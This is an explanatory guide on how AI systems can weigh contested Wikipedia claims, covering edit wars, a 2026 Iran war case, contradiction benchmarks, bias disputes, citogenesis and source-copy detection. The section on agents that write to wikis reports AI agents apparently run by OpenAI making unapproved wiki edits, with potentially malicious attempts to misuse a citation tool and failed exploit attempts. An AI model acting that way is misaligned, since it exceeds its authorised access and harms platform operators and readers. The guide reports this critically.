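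| Full protection | A live edit war, frozen at an arbitrary point | Outside sources |
| Extended confirmed protection | A topic that attracts fights | No change until the system has checked the sentence itself |
| A document could settle the question | The fight may not matter | The document |

These responses are based on judgment, not measured results. The tags in particular can mislead in both directions. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) examined 261 tags that editors had placed on contradictory text and could confirm only 130 of them. Yasseri and colleagues (2012) found that some heavily disputed articles, such as those on Gdańsk and euthanasia, had no controversy tag.

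### A worked case: who won the 2026 Iran war?

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and President Donald Trump signed a memorandum with Iran on June 17. Suppose a user asked an assistant a few days later who had won. The infobox in a copy of Wikipedia's article *2026 Iran war* from about June 23 gave the result as "Iranian victory".

The assistant would start with the history of that line. The label was already there on June 19, when Raw Story's *Wikipedia burns Trump by declaring his military misadventure an 'Iranian victory'* reported on it. The same day, an editor on the talk page proposed "inconclusive" instead, because both sides had claimed victory and won concessions. By about June 23, the label had a "disputed" tag, the end date of June 17 also had a tag, and the page was under extended confirmed protection. There was no stable version to fall back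 on, since a version from before the memorandum would describe a war still in progress.

The next step is to open the footnotes. Raw Story lists commentary from The Atlantic and The Independent, including a piece titled "Iran Has Humiliated Trump". JNS's *Wikipedia page for '2026 Iran War' claims Islamic Republic won* (2026) objects that the cited articles don't say Iran won. In the first, the Indian Express asks who actually won. JNS, a news agency, accuses Wikipedia of anti-Israel bias, but its complaint is easy to check by reading the articles. A president can be humiliated without losing a war, so commentary like this supports "some commentators think Iran came out ahead" much better than it supports an unattributed result.

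Outside sources agree on more than the label suggests. Cook and Mesa (2026), in *Who Won the Iran War?*, a Newsweek article, report that the United States had beaten down Iran's conventional forces but had not fully achieved its other stated aims, which included ending the nuclear threat. The ten experts they asked for a verdict gave differing answers. The Hoover Institution's *Why the Iran War Failed* (2026) includes one essay in which Michael McFaul calls the war a failure for the United States and another that credits Iran's government with a "psychological victory". Trump, an interested party, had claimed "total and complete victory", but Sherman and Jacobson (2026), in *Fact-checking Trump's conclusion that Iran war was a 'total' US victory*, date that claim to a ceasefire in April, more than two months before the memorandum.

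The commentators mostly disagree about what counts as winning. No further document would settle that, so the assistant should give the agreed facts and then the verdicts:

> There is no agreed winner. The US and Israel badly damaged Iran's conventional forces, but the US did not fully achieve its other stated aims, including ending the nuclear threat. Trump claimed total victory in April 2026. Some commentators argued in June that Iran had come out ahead.

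This answer doesn't need to mention Wikipedia. If the user asks about the label itself, the assistant should report it together with its tag. The answer should also include its dates. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* (2026) describes Iranian hardliners attacking their president's call to end the war, two months after it had supposedly ended, so an assistant that gets the question later should search again.

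The Wikipedia article presents casualties more carefully than it presents the result. It lists 16 American soldiers killed "per US" and 32 Israeli soldiers killed "per Israel", and an assistant should keep those attributions.

### Testing whether models recognize a conflict

WikiContradict was the first benchmark built on contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had found. Hou and colleagues wrote its 253 questions from their 130 confirmed tags, and each question comes with two passages that give different answers. In one pair, the passages differ on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. About a third of the contradictions are implicit, so the reader has to do some reasoning to see them. For example, the reader must subtract the deaths on the *Lusitania* from the number aboard to see that two counts of survivors conflict.

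A correct response had to give both answers and favor neither. On 48 questions that people graded, the best of five models, Llama-3-70B, did this 10.4% of the time. Telling the models to watch for contradictions raised Llama's score to 43.8%, but raised GPT-4's only from 6.3% to 10.4%. The models usually picked one passage and ignored the other.

These scores are dated, since all five models are from 2024 or earlier, but another part of the experiment is still a useful warning. The researchers edited the passages so that they agreed, then asked the models to look for contradictions. GPT-4 had found about 88% of the real contradictions, but it also reported one in 56% of the consistent pairs. It was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to flag a real contradiction as a consistent pair (0.88 / 0.56). If 3.3% of facts are in conflict, as Semnani and colleagues estimated for Wikipedia, only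 about one such flag in 20 would be right.

A year later, *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell types of conflict apart. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions with an average of nine Google results each. Two annotators labeled the type of conflict in each set of results, and a third reviewed the labels. The last column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in thinking mode with an ordinary prompt, gave the kind of answer that each type calls for.

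| Type | Example | Answer it calls for | Questions | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer with no hedging | 161 | 78.4% |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | One answer that combines the parts, not a debate | 115 | 83.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of each view | 115 | 36.2% |
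| Outdated information | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage? | The most recent answer | 62 | 74.2%, with misinformation |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The right answer, ignoring the inaccurate source | 5 | 74.2%, with outdated information |

An edit war can involve any type of conflict. The fight over Gdańsk was about complementary information, the one over Garfield's gender was closer to misinformation, and the one over the result of the Iran war was a conflict of opinions. A rule to give both sides whenever editors are fighting would be right only for the Iran war.

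When sources gave conflicting opinions, Gemini often presented a single view or leaned heavily toward one. Its score on these cases rose from 36.2% to 73.3% when it had to name the type of conflict before answering, and to 87.9% when the researchers supplied the correct type. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in recognizing the type, which the best model did correctly 65.3% of the time.

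Naming the type first also lowered Gemini's score on questions with no conflict, from 78.4% to 74.7%. Its typical mistake there was to express doubt or list alternatives when the sources agreed. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the other types don't matter, the extra step helps overall only when more than about 9% of the questions are truly contested, because it loses 3.7 points on questions with no conflict and gains 37.1 on contested ones. A service that mostly answers questions about train times and birthdays would do better without it.

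The scores come from an automatic judge that matched human ratings 89% of the time, and newer models may well do better. The researchers also chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the mix in the table doesn't show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

### The dispute over Wikipedia's slant

The advice to present both sides assumes the system can find both. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, argues that its rules on sources exclude some legitimate views. Editors maintain public ratings of news outlets and class some as "generally unreliable" or "deprecated". DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* recounts Sanger's claim that partisan bias explains why editors accept CNN and The Washington Post but avoid The Federalist and The Epoch Times. Sanger wants to abolish these "source blacklists" and allow rival articles on the same topic, each with a declared viewpoint.

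The argument deserves serious attention because the neutrality policy gives each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources. Biased ratings of those sources would therefore tilt every political article, even if editors followed all the other rules.

Defenders reply that the ratings reflect how accurate an outlet is, and that anyone can challenge them in public. DiResta points to Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, as an example of what happens without such ratings. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. On controversial topics, 85.3% of its pages cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's own pages.

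Those percentages can't show that the ratings are fair, because they are measured against the same ratings. The Stormfront citations are better evidence for the defenders, because few people of any politics would call that forum a reliable source. The 53% figure means that a poor rating doesn't keep an outlet out of Wikipedia altogether.

The conflict escalated in June 2026, when editors banned Sanger from Wikipedia. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors accused him of urging 90,000 followers on X to support a proposed "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity". The editor who closed the discussion found a clear consensus that Sanger had canvassed for support off the site and wasn't there to build an encyclopedia. Many editors also feared that his statements would lead people to expose anonymous volunteers. One dissenting editor called the ban punishment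 for something Sanger might do in the future. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* defends the ban but notes that proposing the project was not an offense in itself. The ban was about conduct, so it provides little evidence about whether the ratings are biased.

Studies of Wikipedia's articles find a moderate lean to the left. A 2024 paper by Puyu Yang and a colleague, reviewed in *Wikipedia's political bias* (Clayoquot and Bayer, 2025), scored the news outlets that Wikipedia cites and found that they lean liberal on average. David Rozado's 2024 report, reviewed in The Signpost (2024), found more negative sentiment attached to right-leaning terms than to left-leaning ones in Wikipedia's text. The report was not peer reviewed, and negative wording can also come from accurate coverage of bad events. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos (2026)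 had four AI models judge both encyclopedias. They rated Wikipedia as the more neutral of the two, but as favorable toward socially liberal politicians.

The direction of a slant can depend on the topic and the language. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which *Who won a 14th century battle* (Bri and Kolbe, 2026) describes as a pro-Israel lobbying group, complains about Wikipedia's coverage of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. ADL's *Damage Done*, from October 2026, says that biased text by banned editors is still in place. *Wikipedia in Wartime* recounts how a small group took over the Croatian edition and introduced far-right narratives.

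*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that little rigorous research exists on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The existing work mostly concerns tone and the choice of sources, and it doesn't show that political articles get more dates, votes or quotations wrong. A builder can reasonably start with the usual level of trust in plain facts in those articles, while putting less trust in their adjectives, their summary labels and the space they give each side.

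For a contested political question, the system should look for each side's best statement of its own position instead of relying on Wikipedia's summary. Reliability ratings of outlets are still useful for deciding whether a factual claim is true. They are much less useful for finding out what people believe, because a magazine with a poor record on facts is still a primary source for its own opinions.

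### Wording the answer

Balance can do harm when the evidence is one-sided. DiResta found that Grokipedia's coverage of vaccines and autism gave prominent space to discredited researchers and retracted papers. An assistant that treats every edit war as a two-sided dispute would make the same mistake. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the assistant should say in the first sentence that they don't. It can add that some people still believe otherwise if that helps the user, but only as a fact about public opinion.

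To decide whether a dispute is real, a system can ask who disagrees and what would change their minds. If specialists who know the evidence disagree, or the question depends on values or definitions, the answer should include both positions. If a document or a large body of research has settled the matter, the number of editors who object doesn't matter. The system should apply this test to each claim rather than to the whole topic, since a topic like the Iran war can include both a disputed claim, such as who won, and a settled one, such as the date Trump signed the memorandum.

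The abstention threshold doesn't help with questions of value, because there is no single right answer whose probability the system could estimate. The system should instead describe the disagreement, starting with whatever the sides agree on. It should then name the people or groups who hold each view and give their main reason, because "some say" is too vague to check. The space for each view should reflect its support among people who know the evidence, so a lone dissenter doesn't get half of the answer.

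Language models are unreliable at judging whether wording is fair. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked language models to identify edits that broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The models were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some labeled almost all the edits as biased, while others missed most of the biased ones. A builder should have people from each side of a dispute read a sample of the model's answers and say whether they would accept the description of their position.

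## Citation laundering: when several sources are one

Checking a doubtful Wikipedia claim against outside sources helps only if those sources didn't get it from Wikipedia. In citation laundering, other writers repeat an unsupported claim, and someone then cites them as support for it. When the claim starts in Wikipedia, editors call this citogenesis, a word from a 2011 cartoon by Randall Munroe. A newspaper, a book and dozens of websites may then match a Wikipedia article because they all depend on one edit to it.

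### How a false sentence gets a footnote

The British comedian Dave Gorman once read in his Wikipedia biography that he had taken a break from stand-up for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. He had never done it. The talk page of Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents* includes a transcript of his account, along with the dates that an editor worked out:

1. In January 2014, someone added the claim to the biography without a source.
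2. In September 2014, the Northern Echo, a newspaper in Darlington, England, repeated it as fact in an article about Gorman's television show.
3. Gorman wrote on Twitter that the claim was false, and an editor soon deleted it.
4. A couple of days later, someone restored the sentence with a footnote to the Northern Echo.
5. Gorman described the whole loop on his show in November 2016. The editor who looked into it found no source for the hitchhike older than the newspaper article.

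Once the footnote was in place, checking it made the false sentence look more reliable, because a system that opened it would have found the claim in a real newspaper. The only warning was that the sentence was eight months older than its source.

The person such a loop concerns usually doesn't expose it. In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also call it "a Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up as a joke. Eric Randall told the story in a May 2014 New Yorker article, reposted at facts.museum. By then the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book from the University of Chicago had used the name, and the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 Telegraph article for it. Randall found no online mention of the name from before Breves's edit.

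Randall also pointed out that the claim was no longer quite false, since by 2014 some people did call coatis Brazilian aardvarks. Repetition can make a name real, though it can't make a hitchhike have happened. Something similar probably happened with "crystallogen", a name for the group of chemical elements that includes carbon and silicon. An editor traced it to a French Wikipedia article from 2006, and it was appearing in chemistry papers by 2013. If a user asks about a name like this, an assistant can say that people use it and where it seems to have come from.

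Official sources can pick up these claims too. From 2012, Wikipedia's list of harvest festivals included "Ysolo", an invented celebration of the eggplant harvest in Albania. A blog copied it in 2013, and the name ended up on a mountain on the dwarf planet Ceres. The US Geological Survey changed the name in December 2016 "to correct an error". Its database was the right place to look up the mountain's name, but it wasn't evidence that the festival existed.

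The list can't show how common citogenesis is, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed. One editor suspected that most of its entries lack the last step, in which Wikipedia cites the source that copied it. That step makes little difference for an AI system, because a newspaper that copied Wikipedia isn't an independent source, whether or not anyone cites it.

### What shared origins do to the odds

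An evidence root is the original act of fact-gathering behind one or more reports of a claim, such as a reporter's interview or a clerk's entry in a register. Under Bayes' rule, a system can multiply likelihood ratios only for independent evidence, so it should count roots rather than pages.

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 10, and three outlets then report it. Each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 5.

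| Where the three reports came from | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate roots | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 12.5 to 1 in favor | 93% |
| Two roots, because one outlet copied another | 5 × 5 = 25 | 2.5 to 1 in favor | 71% |
| One root | 5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The Wikipedia sentence under examination | 1 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The last row is citogenesis. The starting odds already take account of the Wikipedia sentence, so three outlets that copied it add nothing.

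A system often can't tell whether outlets copied one another, and even a small chance of copying matters a great deal. Say each outlet would report this claim 50% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, which gives the ratio of 5. If they work separately, all three report a true claim 12.5% of the time (0.5³) and a false one 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If two of them simply reprint the third, the figures are 50% and 10%. With a 10% chance that they reprint, the combined ratio is

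(0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 15.

The odds in favor are then only 1.5 to 1, or 60%, compared with 93% if the outlets were certain to be independent. Three outlets rarely make the same false report independently, so when all three do, copying is probably the reason.

A reprinted story can add evidence if the editor checks it first. An editor who phones a witness before reprinting has created a second independent source. Just reading the story over for plausibility adds a little evidence, with a ratio much lower than 5.

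Researchers in data integration, the field that combines databases, worked on this problem well before language models. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy a third, and a simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

Their way of detecting copying is to look for shared mistakes. There is only one right answer, so good sources will often agree on it without any contact. There are many wrong answers, and two sources are unlikely to hit on the same one by chance. For example, suppose that each source is wrong 5% of the time, that each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a source that copies takes 80% of its answers from the other:

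| What the two sources share | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 90.25% | 94.05% | 1.04 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.025% | 4.005% | 160 |

A single shared mistake is therefore far better evidence of copying than a single shared right answer. But some mistakes are easy to make, and two writers may well make one of those independently.

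Finding shared mistakes is a circular problem, because it requires knowing which answers are wrong, and copying affects the vote used to decide that. Dong and colleagues start with provisional answers, estimate which sources copy from others, reduce the weight of probable copies and repeat until the results stop changing. The method needs many facts from each source, so a system with one question and five web pages usually has to rely on dates and wording instead.

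### How language models count copies

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measures how much news is copied and whether language models detect the copying. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had a near-copy at a different outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many articles' copies.

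They also labeled 150 of the matching pairs. Stories from news agencies accounted for 52, sharing between outlets with the same owner for 40, licensed content for 22 and press releases for 8. Another 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages. A system that looks only for agency credits would miss many of these copies.

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models couldn't know the answers. Four models each read one or more reports of a claim from invented outlets and answered "True" or "False". The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

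| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three copies, with a table of origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Three copies of one report provide no more evidence than the report itself, so each judge's "three copies" figure should match its "one report" figure. For the two small models, Llama and phi4, the figures were far apart. Llama was mainly responding to the number of outlets, because it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Ten copies persuaded both small models less than three did, and the researchers could not fully explain why. In other work they cite, repetition reversed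 models' preference for institutional sources.

Telling models that the reports shared one source didn't reliably help. The two small models largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no claims when it saw the note, although it had accepted 64% of the claims from one unlabeled report. It even rejected true claims about invented people, so it was treating the note as a warning instead of counting the reports as one. When a note wrongly described the reports as independent, no model became significantly more trusting. A false label is therefore more likely to make a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true news than accept false news.

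All four models are now old, and newer ones may be better at counting independent sources. A builder can run the same test on a current model in an afternoon by showing it some invented claims once and then three times, with and without a correct note about where they came from.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model can't discount copies, ordinary software can remove them first. Metales and colleagues used software to group reports it identified as copies into chains, then showed the judge only the earliest report in each chain.

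In a simulation where a small model kept learning from the claims a judge accepted, this reduced the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points across the four judges. The average loss of true claims was at most 4.2 points. Accepting any claim after three reports did much worse, letting in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims.

Counting chains without a judge also failed. The software recognized a lightly edited copy 92% of the time, so with ten copies of a lie, it had a 57% chance (1 − 0.92^10) of missing at least one and counting it as a second source. The rule also blocked half of the true claims in this simulation, because only one chain reported them.

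Software that compares text can miss rewritten copies. Three language models each reworded 200 articles, and the software recognized none of them. The researchers therefore added a test that treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations are new. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When the researchers also told phi4 to invent a few details, the test caught 74%.

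They then tried both tools on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims. The figures are the share of claims each judge accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in exact or near-exact copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewritten copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
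| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The result in the top row is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same software to find those copies. Llama's acceptance of true claims also fell by ten points, because repetition had been making it more likely to accept those too.

Removing copies doesn't catch collusion, in which two outlets agree to publish the same lie but write their own articles. The new-details test also misses most ordinary journalism based on a shared source. Reporters who reworked the same agency story or press release usually added names and figures of their own, and the test recognized only 17% of these cases.

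Citogenesis would be even harder for these tools to detect. If a journalist takes one date from Wikipedia and reports everything else firsthand, nearly every sentence in the article is new. Neither test would link the article to the Wikipedia page, so a system has to trace the individual claim.

### Tracing a claim to its root

The Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, went on sale in June 1989. From March 2009, its Wikipedia article gave the year as 1991. In April 2011, leaked files showed that US interrogators at Guantanamo Bay had treated the watch as a possible sign of links to al-Qaeda, and newspapers wrote about it. Winterman originally gave 1991 as the launch year in *Casio F-91W*, an article for BBC News Magazine. Two days later, McGuirk (2011) called the watch a "humble 1991 timepiece" in the Guardian article *Casio's F-91W watch*.

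A system that met this conflict before anyone had corrected it could have traced the date in four steps.

1. *Find the earliest appearance.* The revision history shows which edit introduced the year. If the claim has stayed on the page since then, the system can check a version halfway through the history and keep halving the range, which takes about ten lookups for 1,000 edits. It should also search news and book archives for the oldest dated use, as well as Wikipedia's other languages and sister projects. "Crystallogen" reached the English Wiktionary six years after it appeared in French.
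2. *Compare the dates.* A source from before the edit can't have copied it. The BBC and Guardian articles came out two years after the edit, so either could have. The publication date may not apply to the sentence, however. The BBC's page still carries an article from 2011, but the launch year in it dates from a correction on January 6, 2022.
3. *Look for shared wording and shared mistakes.* Both articles had the same wrong year. If they had both correctly given 1989, it would have said almost nothing about copying.
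4. *Group the reports by evidence root.* Wikipedia, the BBC and the Guardian probably belong together. Casio, which confirmed 1989 to people who asked, is a separate root.

Three pages support 1991 and one supports 1989, but the three pages all trace back to one source. That leaves one original source for each year, and the source for 1989 is the company that made the watch.

The grouping is an inference. Nobody has shown where Winterman got the year, and McGuirk might have taken it from Wikipedia or from the BBC. McGuirk's choice doesn't affect the count, because the root is the same either way. But if both had used an old catalog with a misprint, the catalog would be the root, and it might also explain the Wikipedia edit.

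The BBC article also shows why a system should trace individual claims instead of whole articles. Winterman interviewed the head of marketing at Casio UK, so the remarks about the watch's popularity come from the company. The account of Guantanamo depends on the leaked files. Neither source makes the launch year more reliable. But because the article includes an interview with the company, a system could easily treat it as firsthand evidence for everything about the product and give the year too much weight.

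Wikipedia's rules made the mistake hard to fix. Editors can't cite a private message from a manufacturer, while a BBC article normally counts as reliable. Editors changed the year only in 2019, after the television station KSNV published an article about the error that they could cite. The editor who had exposed the eggplant festival faced the same rule. When he reported an email from the USGS confirming the new name, another editor replied that an email wasn't a reliable source, but the agency's public page settled the question.

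Tracing a claim can also show that it didn't start in Wikipedia. One editor suspected citogenesis behind the claim that bridesmaids once served to ward off evil spirits, partly because wedding websites used such similar wording. Another editor looked further and concluded that the claim was probably wrong but hadn't started in Wikipedia. Failing to find an older source is only weak evidence of citogenesis, since many old books and newspapers are not online.

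Tracing takes time, so a system should do it only when it could change the answer. It can check this easily by calculating the odds as if all the agreeing reports came from one source. If the answer still clears the confidence threshold, tracing can wait. If it clears the threshold only when every report counts separately, the system needs to trace them.

### Grokipedia and loops that run through AI

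AI systems make copies that are harder to recognize, because they reword what they copy. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, is the largest example. Taha Yasseri compared it with Wikipedia and found that it "largely repackages existing human-curated content" and closely resembles Wikipedia in meaning and style. If the two encyclopedias agree, a system should assume they share a source unless Grokipedia cites something that Wikipedia doesn't.

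Grokipedia's citations do differ from Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) compared 72 pairs of articles on the subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most, such as climate change and Lionel Messi. Grokipedia's articles were longer, averaging about 14,200 words against 11,400, but had fewer citations, 321 against 493. They relied less on academic work and more on user-generated content and civic organizations. The gap may be different for obscure subjects.

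With fewer citations, a system can trace fewer claims. Wikipedia's revision history names the account that added a sentence, but a sentence from a language model may have come from the model's training data, a retrieved page or no source at all. Different footnotes can still lead back to the same source. If software takes a claim from Wikipedia and then searches for a page to support it, it may find one that copied Wikipedia.

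Chatbots have begun to cite Grokipedia. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen test questions. Those results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

An error could travel in a full loop if Grokipedia reworded it from Wikipedia, a chatbot repeated it with a link to Grokipedia, a journalist used the chatbot's answer, and a Wikipedia editor cited the journalist. Each step is plausible, and some have already happened separately. After two rewrites, a search for matching text would probably miss the connection, but the shared mistake would remain. When a retrieved page is AI-written, the safest policy is to use it to find sources and give the page itself no weight as evidence.

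### Agents that write to wikis

An agent with a web browser can also edit the encyclopedia it reads. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found unapproved edits to its wikis by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Foundation published a list of the edits and said almost all were tests. The Foundation also reported that agents had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts, and that their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

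Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that some of the edits were "potentially malicious" attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Holt (2026), in *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, reports that the Foundation was "deeply concerned" about what rogue agents could do to platforms like its own.

These three news stories all rely on the Foundation's statement, so they should count as one source. They also show how a detail can change in retelling. Greig describes the edits as "not published", but the Foundation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, said only that they were not on pages "with visibility to general readers". An assistant asked whether agents had changed Wikipedia should therefore read the statement itself. The edits are not a case of citogenesis, since general readers didn't see them and nobody has linked them to a false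 claim in an article.

An agent that corrected Wikipedia articles using what its model learned in training would make one source look like two, even if its operator meant well. Suppose the model learned that a bridge opened in 1934, and the agent finds 1932 in Wikipedia and changes it. The next agent built on the same model will find 1934 in the article and appear to have two sources for the date, though both come from the same model. With thousands of copies of one model at work, a single mistake in training could spread to many pages, each of which would then seem to confirm it.

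Agents would also get many corrections wrong. If only about one flagged statement in six is false, as in the earlier estimate for Wikipedia, an agent that edited every flagged statement would damage about five true ones for each false one it replaced. It might also replace the false ones incorrectly.

Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves them. ClueBot NG, which reverts obvious vandalism, works under that system. A builder who wants an agent to fix a specific kind of error, such as citations of retracted papers, can ask for approval for that task. A general-purpose assistant that comes across a mistake while answering a question has no such approval.

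Holding back means a known error stays up and misleads more readers. If the mistake is dangerous, such as a wrong drug dose, the operator should have a person look at it immediately. For most errors, a check by someone who isn't relying on the same model is worth a delay of a day or two.

The agent should answer its user from the better source and report the error to the user or its operator. A useful report gives the exact sentence, the date it first appeared, what its footnote contains and a link to the evidence against it. A person can then check the report and raise the error on the article's talk page. The agent shouldn't post there by itself, because a talk-page comment is also an edit to the wiki. Operators should merge duplicate reports first, or volunteers could mistake the same complaint from many agents for independent findings.

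## When the reference disagrees with primary documents or the news

The original source of a claim is often a court ruling, a company filing or a person who was there. When that source disagrees with the Wikipedia article, neither trusting the source closest to the event nor preferring secondary sources, as Wikipedia's own rules mostly do, works for every claim. People close to an event know more about it but may also have more reason to slant their account.

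### Philip Roth and *The Human Stain*

In *An Open Letter to Wikipedia*, which The New Yorker posted on September 7, 2012, Philip Roth objected to Wikipedia's description of his novel *The Human Stain* (2000) as "allegedly inspired by the life of the writer Anatole Broyard". The novel is about Coleman Silk, a professor who hides his Black ancestry. Broyard, a New York Times critic, had also passed as white. Silk's downfall begins when he asks whether two absent students exist or are "spooks", a word for ghosts that is also a slur for Black people.

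Roth had first asked for a deletion through an intermediary. A Wikipedia administrator replied that the author was the greatest authority on his own work, "but we require secondary sources". In the letter, Roth explained that the real origin was an incident in 1985, when his friend Melvin Tumin, a sociologist at Princeton, asked the same question about two absent students. The students turned out to be Black, and Tumin had to defend himself for months before the university cleared him.

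Roth had a strong case because only he could know firsthand what had inspired him. His account also named a person, a place and a year, so others could check whether the incident happened, though not whether it led to the book.

But Roth was also an interested party, and his memory was fallible. He wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never been in the company of any of Broyard's family, and that he had never attended a literary event with Broyard. Salon's *Does Philip Roth know what inspired his novel?* (2012) includes a reply by Broyard's daughter, Bliss, who remembered her father introducing her to Roth at a literary party on November 23, 1988. She allowed that Roth might have forgotten. Roth also dated Tumin's death to 1995, although the obituary whose headline he quoted had appeared in March 1994. Neither slip disproves his account of the novel's origin, but another witness or a dated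 record can correct such details.

The two sides were also partly arguing about different claims. The Longest Now's blog post *Open Letterer* (2012) quotes a defense from the article's discussion page that the passage was about the novel's reception and reported the view of a critic, Michiko Kakutani. Roth could deny that Broyard had inspired him, but critics had still thought so. Bliss Broyard similarly thought Roth should have the last word on who inspired his characters, but not on what readers concluded about them. Wikipedia could have avoided some of the trouble by naming the critics, since "allegedly" leaves out who made the allegation.

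Wikipedia cited Roth's letter after The New Yorker published it. *The Delightful Absurdity of Wikipedia*, a commentary on the dispute, suggests that the administrators may have read the policy too narrowly, and treats the published letter as the secondary source they had wanted. But it was still Roth's own account. The 2024 wording of Wikipedia's no original research policy classes opinion pieces as primary sources, which editors may use with care if a reputable publisher has printed them. Publication made the letter easier to authenticate but added no independent evidence about the novel. Once an AI system knows that Roth wrote the letter, it should give his account about the same weight whether or not it was published.

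The letter is clearly a better source for what Roth wrote than the news coverage. Associated Press (2012) left out "allegedly" and gave Tumin's name as "Turin". If a user asks what inspired the novel, an assistant can answer that Roth credited an incident involving Tumin, and that some critics saw Broyard in the main character, which Roth denied.

### Which source to prefer for each kind of claim

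A system should identify the kind of claim before it ranks the sources, because whether a source is primary or secondary depends on the claim. In an example from Wikipedia's no original research policy, a military historian's book about the Second World War may be a secondary source on the war but a primary source on the author's own service. The preferences below are starting points based on judgment, not measured results.

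| Kind of claim | Usually prefer | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| What a document contains | The document | A later version has replaced it |
| A date or figure in an official record | The record | The record measures something slightly different |
| A statement that serves the speaker's interests | An independent source | The claim is about the speaker's own intentions |
| What a document or a novel means | Specialists who have analyzed it | The wording leaves no real doubt |
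| What scientists broadly agree on | A recent review of many studies | Decisive evidence has appeared since the review |
| A breaking event | The most recent first-hand fact-gathering | The newer source covers only part of the event |

A registry office or a stock-market regulator collects information under fixed rules, usually soon after the event, so its records are normally more reliable than anyone's memory. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI research on companies and industries, ranks sources in four levels: official filings and final regulations, then research with published methods and formal datasets, then reputable media and analysts' reports, and last, informal or unverified sources.

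In that test, the best of nine models scored 33.37%. Failures to find information caused only 12% to 14% of errors, while more than 70% came from working out an answer from several figures, or from handling figures that conflicted or didn't exist. So if an agent's figure from a filing differs from Wikipedia's, the agent should check its own work too. It may have compared a financial year with a calendar year, or a parent company with one of its subsidiaries.

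The likelihood ratio measures how much a self-interested statement should change the odds. Suppose a company with a safe product would call it safe 95% of the time, and a company with an unsafe one would do so 80% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so the statement hardly changes the odds. But suppose a company would admit a danger 10% of the time when it is real and only 0.1% of the time when it isn't. An admission then has a ratio of 100. So a system shouldn't discount everything an interested party says, because a statement against that party's interests can be strong evidence.

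A court ruling's effect on other cases depends on law that the ruling may not explain, so relying on a legal analysis is usually safer than relying on the agent's own reading. If no analysis exists yet, the agent can offer its reading and label it as its own.

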